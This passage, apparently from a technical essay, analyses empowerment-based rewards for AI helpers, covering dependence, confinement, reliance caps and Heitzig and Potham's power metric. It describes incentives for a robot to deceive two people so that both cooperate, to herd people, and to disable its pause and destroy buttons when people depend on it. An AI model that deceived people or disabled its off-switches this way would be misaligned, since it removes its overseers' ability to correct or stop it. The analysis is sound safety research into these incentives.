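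If the helper's reward is the co-player's empowerment with the helper present, losing the footpaths does not lower that reward. If closing them made room for a wider road that served 32 places, the reward would rise to 5 bits and the helper would have a reason to close them.

One repair is to also measure the options that remain without the helper. If this second measurement has weight $w$, keeping the footpaths earns $4(1-w) + 2w$, while replacing them with the wider road earns $5(1-w)$. The helper keeps the footpaths only if $w$ is more than one third. With a smaller weight, the reward for the extra service outweighs the loss of independence.

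Counting only the lower of the two measurements would protect the footpaths however large the road is. But it would also remove the reason to provide the cart, because the co-player has 2 bits without the helper whether or not there is a cart.

The helper also has to estimate what the co-player could do alone, which it may never observe if it is always present. The estimate must start from the world as the helper would leave it, because in a world where the helper never existed, the footpaths it has closed would still be open. Giving a large weight to the co-player's unaided options could also lead the helper to withhold useful service so that the co-player keeps practising.

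### What the co-player can guarantee

Oberman measures a person's power by what they can secure even if the adviser does its worst. For a goal described by a utility function $u$, the guaranteed value is

$$W_u = \max_{\pi}\min_{\sigma} V_u^{\pi,\sigma},$$

where $\pi$ is the person's plan, $\sigma$ is the adviser's choice of messages and $V$ is the resulting value. The person picks the plan with the best worst case. Oberman uses this to measure losses and does not propose it as a reward, but the earlier examples show what would happen if a designer did.

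An agent rewarded for what the co-player can guarantee would open the locked door and give up the key, which transfer empowerment made worth keeping. While the agent holds the key, the co-player can guarantee only that it stays in its cell, even if the agent has always unlocked the door on request. If the agent opens the door for good and has no other influence, the co-player can choose among eight cells.

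Dependence would no longer raise the reward either. A robot that finds power elsewhere with probability $q$ can guarantee staying active only with that probability, however generous the charger's owner has been. The owner could raise that probability by repairing other chargers or by giving the robot its own charger. Giving the robot the charger therefore earns a higher reward than lending it, the opposite of the result for transfer empowerment.

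Whether the measure detects herding depends on how it models the co-player's reactions. Suppose a co-player runs from a harmless dog. If the measure assumes the co-player can choose the best plan, the co-player can still guarantee as much as before, and the measure misses the bluff. If it instead assumes the co-player will run nine times out of ten whatever it intends, the co-player can guarantee its chosen direction only 10% of the time. Oberman takes the second approach, treating reliance as a fixed share of behaviour when calculating the guarantee.

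This severity can penalize harmless advice. At a reliance of 0.8, the guarantee falls to 20% of the person's unaided value even if the adviser only ever recommends what they would have done anyway. Oberman's wider measure of loss gives credit for actual help, so the net loss in this case is zero, but a reward for guarantees alone gives no such credit. Under that reward, the helper would earn nothing for the cart unless the co-player could use it without the helper's consent, and the helper might do best to go where it could not interfere.

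The guarantee also depends on the goal, so there is no single value to maximise. Oberman compares a wealthy but housebound person with a poor but mobile one, each of whom has an advantage the other lacks. To turn the measure into one reward, a designer has to choose which goals count and how much weight each gets.

### Counting goals instead of outcomes

Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, do propose a reward. Their measure considers many goals a person might have, without guessing which one they actually have. It takes the probability of achieving each goal, raises it to a power greater than one, adds up the results and takes the base-2 logarithm. With squared probabilities,

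$$W = \log_2 \sum_g V_g^2.$$

The squaring favours reliable help. Suppose a robot can do task A or task B, and the person might want either. If two labelled buttons reliably start the two tasks, the person's score is 1 bit. If the robot just does A, the score is 0. If the buttons work but have no labels, the person can only guess, and the score is −1.

The model assumes that the person plans for the worst action the robot has not ruled out. So a robot that commits to responding to a button in a particular way makes the person's choices more effective and gets more reward. But the power score is calculated from the robot's actual policy, not the worst case. This is the main difference from Oberman's guarantee, and it means the score still includes options that exist only while the robot helps.

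Heitzig and Potham trained a robot in a grid with a locked door to increase a simulated human's power on this measure. In all five runs, the robot fetched the key, unlocked the door and moved out of the way. This is good evidence that the reward gives the robot no incentive to confine the human, at least in a small world with one human.

The robot still has an incentive to herd people. Heitzig and Potham describe two people who each choose whether to cooperate. If they correctly predict each other, one is certain to achieve their goal and the other has a one-in-three chance. If the robot makes each believe that the other will not cooperate, both cooperate, and each has a three-in-four chance. The robot gets more reward by deceiving them. Heitzig and Potham suggest penalising the gap between what people expect each other to do and what they actually do.

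To reduce dependence, they suggest making the robot assume that it may at some point start acting at random or even against human power. This is more effective with their reward than with a simple average of bits because, in their main setting, the loss of a person's last bit of power outweighs any gain to someone who already has at least one bit. The reward is similarly averse to loss when the robot weighs a future in which it works against one in which it fails.

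In a simplified one-person version, the reward is $-1/X$, where $X$ is the number of places the person can reach for certain. Suppose the robot with the cart expects to fail with probability $p$, leaving the person with whatever footpaths remain. Replacing the footpaths with the wider road then raises the expected reward only if $p$ is below 4%, compared with one third under a plain average of bits. However, a robot that considers itself very reliable would still close the footpaths.

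Dependence can also weaken the person's control over the robot, because a robot has more reason to disable its stop buttons when the person can achieve little without it. Heitzig and Potham analyse a robot that can disable its pause and destroy buttons. In one calculation, the person can achieve 100 goals with the robot's help and has a 1% chance of pressing each button whenever it is available. The robot disables both buttons only if the person could achieve about one goal or fewer without it. Otherwise it usually leaves the pause button working.

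### Limiting influence directly

A designer could leave the reward alone and limit how much influence the agent can have. Checking each message separately is not enough. In Oberman's model of an adviser, a message can shift a person's behaviour by at most their current reliance, so every message passes a test that uses current reliance as the limit, even as that reliance grows.

A cap holds reliance below a fixed level $\bar e$ throughout the relationship. For rewards between 0 and 1 per round and a discount factor $\gamma$, the person's guaranteed value then stays within

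$$\frac{\bar e}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

of what they could achieve alone from the same situation. With a cap of 5% and $\gamma = 0.9$, the limit is 5 out of a possible 10. Small influences can do that much damage because a single bad step may spoil everything that follows.

Oberman illustrates this with a world that has a good state and a bad state that the person can't leave. If the adviser always steers towards the bad state, then with the same cap and discount factor, the person loses about 3.1 of their 10 units of discounted value. After 50 rounds, they have a 92% chance of being in the bad state. The cap still protects what they can do from there, but it can't return them to the good state.

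If reliance is reset to zero at the start of each session and sessions are short enough, as in the example with 15 rounds, an adviser rewarded for approval has no reason to build reliance. But a reset does not limit how far reliance can rise within a session. If each message closes a tenth of the remaining gap to full reliance, reliance can reach 77% by the last of 15 rounds. A reset also does not undo earlier steering, so the adviser can still eventually push the person into the bad state over many sessions.

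Resets are also much less effective when the adviser is rewarded for transfer empowerment. The adviser then loses no reward by building reliance, and setting that loss to zero in Oberman's formula shortens the longest safe session from 15 rounds to one.

A cap limits good advice along with bad, and a reset erases useful memory. Neither safeguard restores skills the person has lost through disuse. Oberman also points out that the people who maintain a cap may themselves rely on the system, which could weaken the cap over time.

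A cap on reliance does nothing about walls or chargers. For those, a designer could cap the reward instead, for example by rewarding only the first bit of transfer empowerment. On the ring, an agent facing a co-player with eight free moves would restrict the co-player to four and then stop, because it would already have the full bit. In the open field, the agent would gain nothing by making the co-player follow more than about 81% of the time. But a charger's owner reaches one bit exactly when the co-player's last alternative disappears, so this cap would not protect the co-player's outside options unless the agent had another source of influence.

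### What an influence reward is still good for

A designer who dropped transfer empowerment because it is so hard to make safe would also lose its benefits. Transfer empowerment helped a speaker guide a listener past obstacles and kept a game companion from abandoning its player at a corridor. Salge and Polani argue that agents cannot interact or coordinate at all unless at least one can affect what the other perceives.

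Rewarding an agent for its co-player's empowerment does not always keep the agent close enough to help. In one simulation, a robot could block a laser beam for a person. Once the robot was too far away to affect the person, the person's empowerment was the same wherever the robot stood. A robot with a short planning horizon that had wandered off would therefore have no reason to come back.

If the designer only wants the agent to stay within reach, the reversed channel can achieve this with less incentive to take control. It may also provide some of the coordination. The speaker's influence on the listener is transfer empowerment for the speaker and reversed transfer empowerment for the listener, so a designer can reward the listener for responding reliably without rewarding the speaker for control. This is not possible when the listener is a person, because the designer cannot train a person's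 reactions.

If the designer does keep transfer empowerment, its weight relative to the co-player's own empowerment matters. On the ring of eight cells with $k$ free moves, a reward with weight $\alpha_T$ on transfer empowerment and $\alpha_B$ on the co-player's empowerment is

$$\alpha_T(3-\log_2 k) + \alpha_B\log_2 k.$$

The agent gets more reward for leaving its co-player free than for restraining it whenever $\alpha_B$ is larger than $\alpha_T$. With the game companion's weights of 0.5 and 0.3, the agent gets 1.5 points when the co-player has all eight moves and 0.9 when the co-player is fully restrained.

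The same mixture makes dependence worse. In the cart example, a reward for the co-player's options alone was the same whether the footpaths were open or gone. Adding transfer empowerment rewards the helper for closing them. Suppose the helper decides only whether to offer the cart, and the co-player then picks at random among the places it can reach. The helper has 0.56 bits of influence if the footpaths are open and 0.83 if they are gone. With transfer empowerment weighted at 0.3, closing them adds about 0.08 points to the helper's reward.

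A modest reward for what the co-player can do alone would cancel this gain. Closing the footpaths removes 2 bits of the co-player's unaided options, so a weight of just over 0.04 on those options is enough to keep the paths open. If closing them also made room for the wider road, the extra bit of aided options would add another 0.5 points to the agent's reward, and the weight would have to be at least 0.29, even before counting any further gain in influence.
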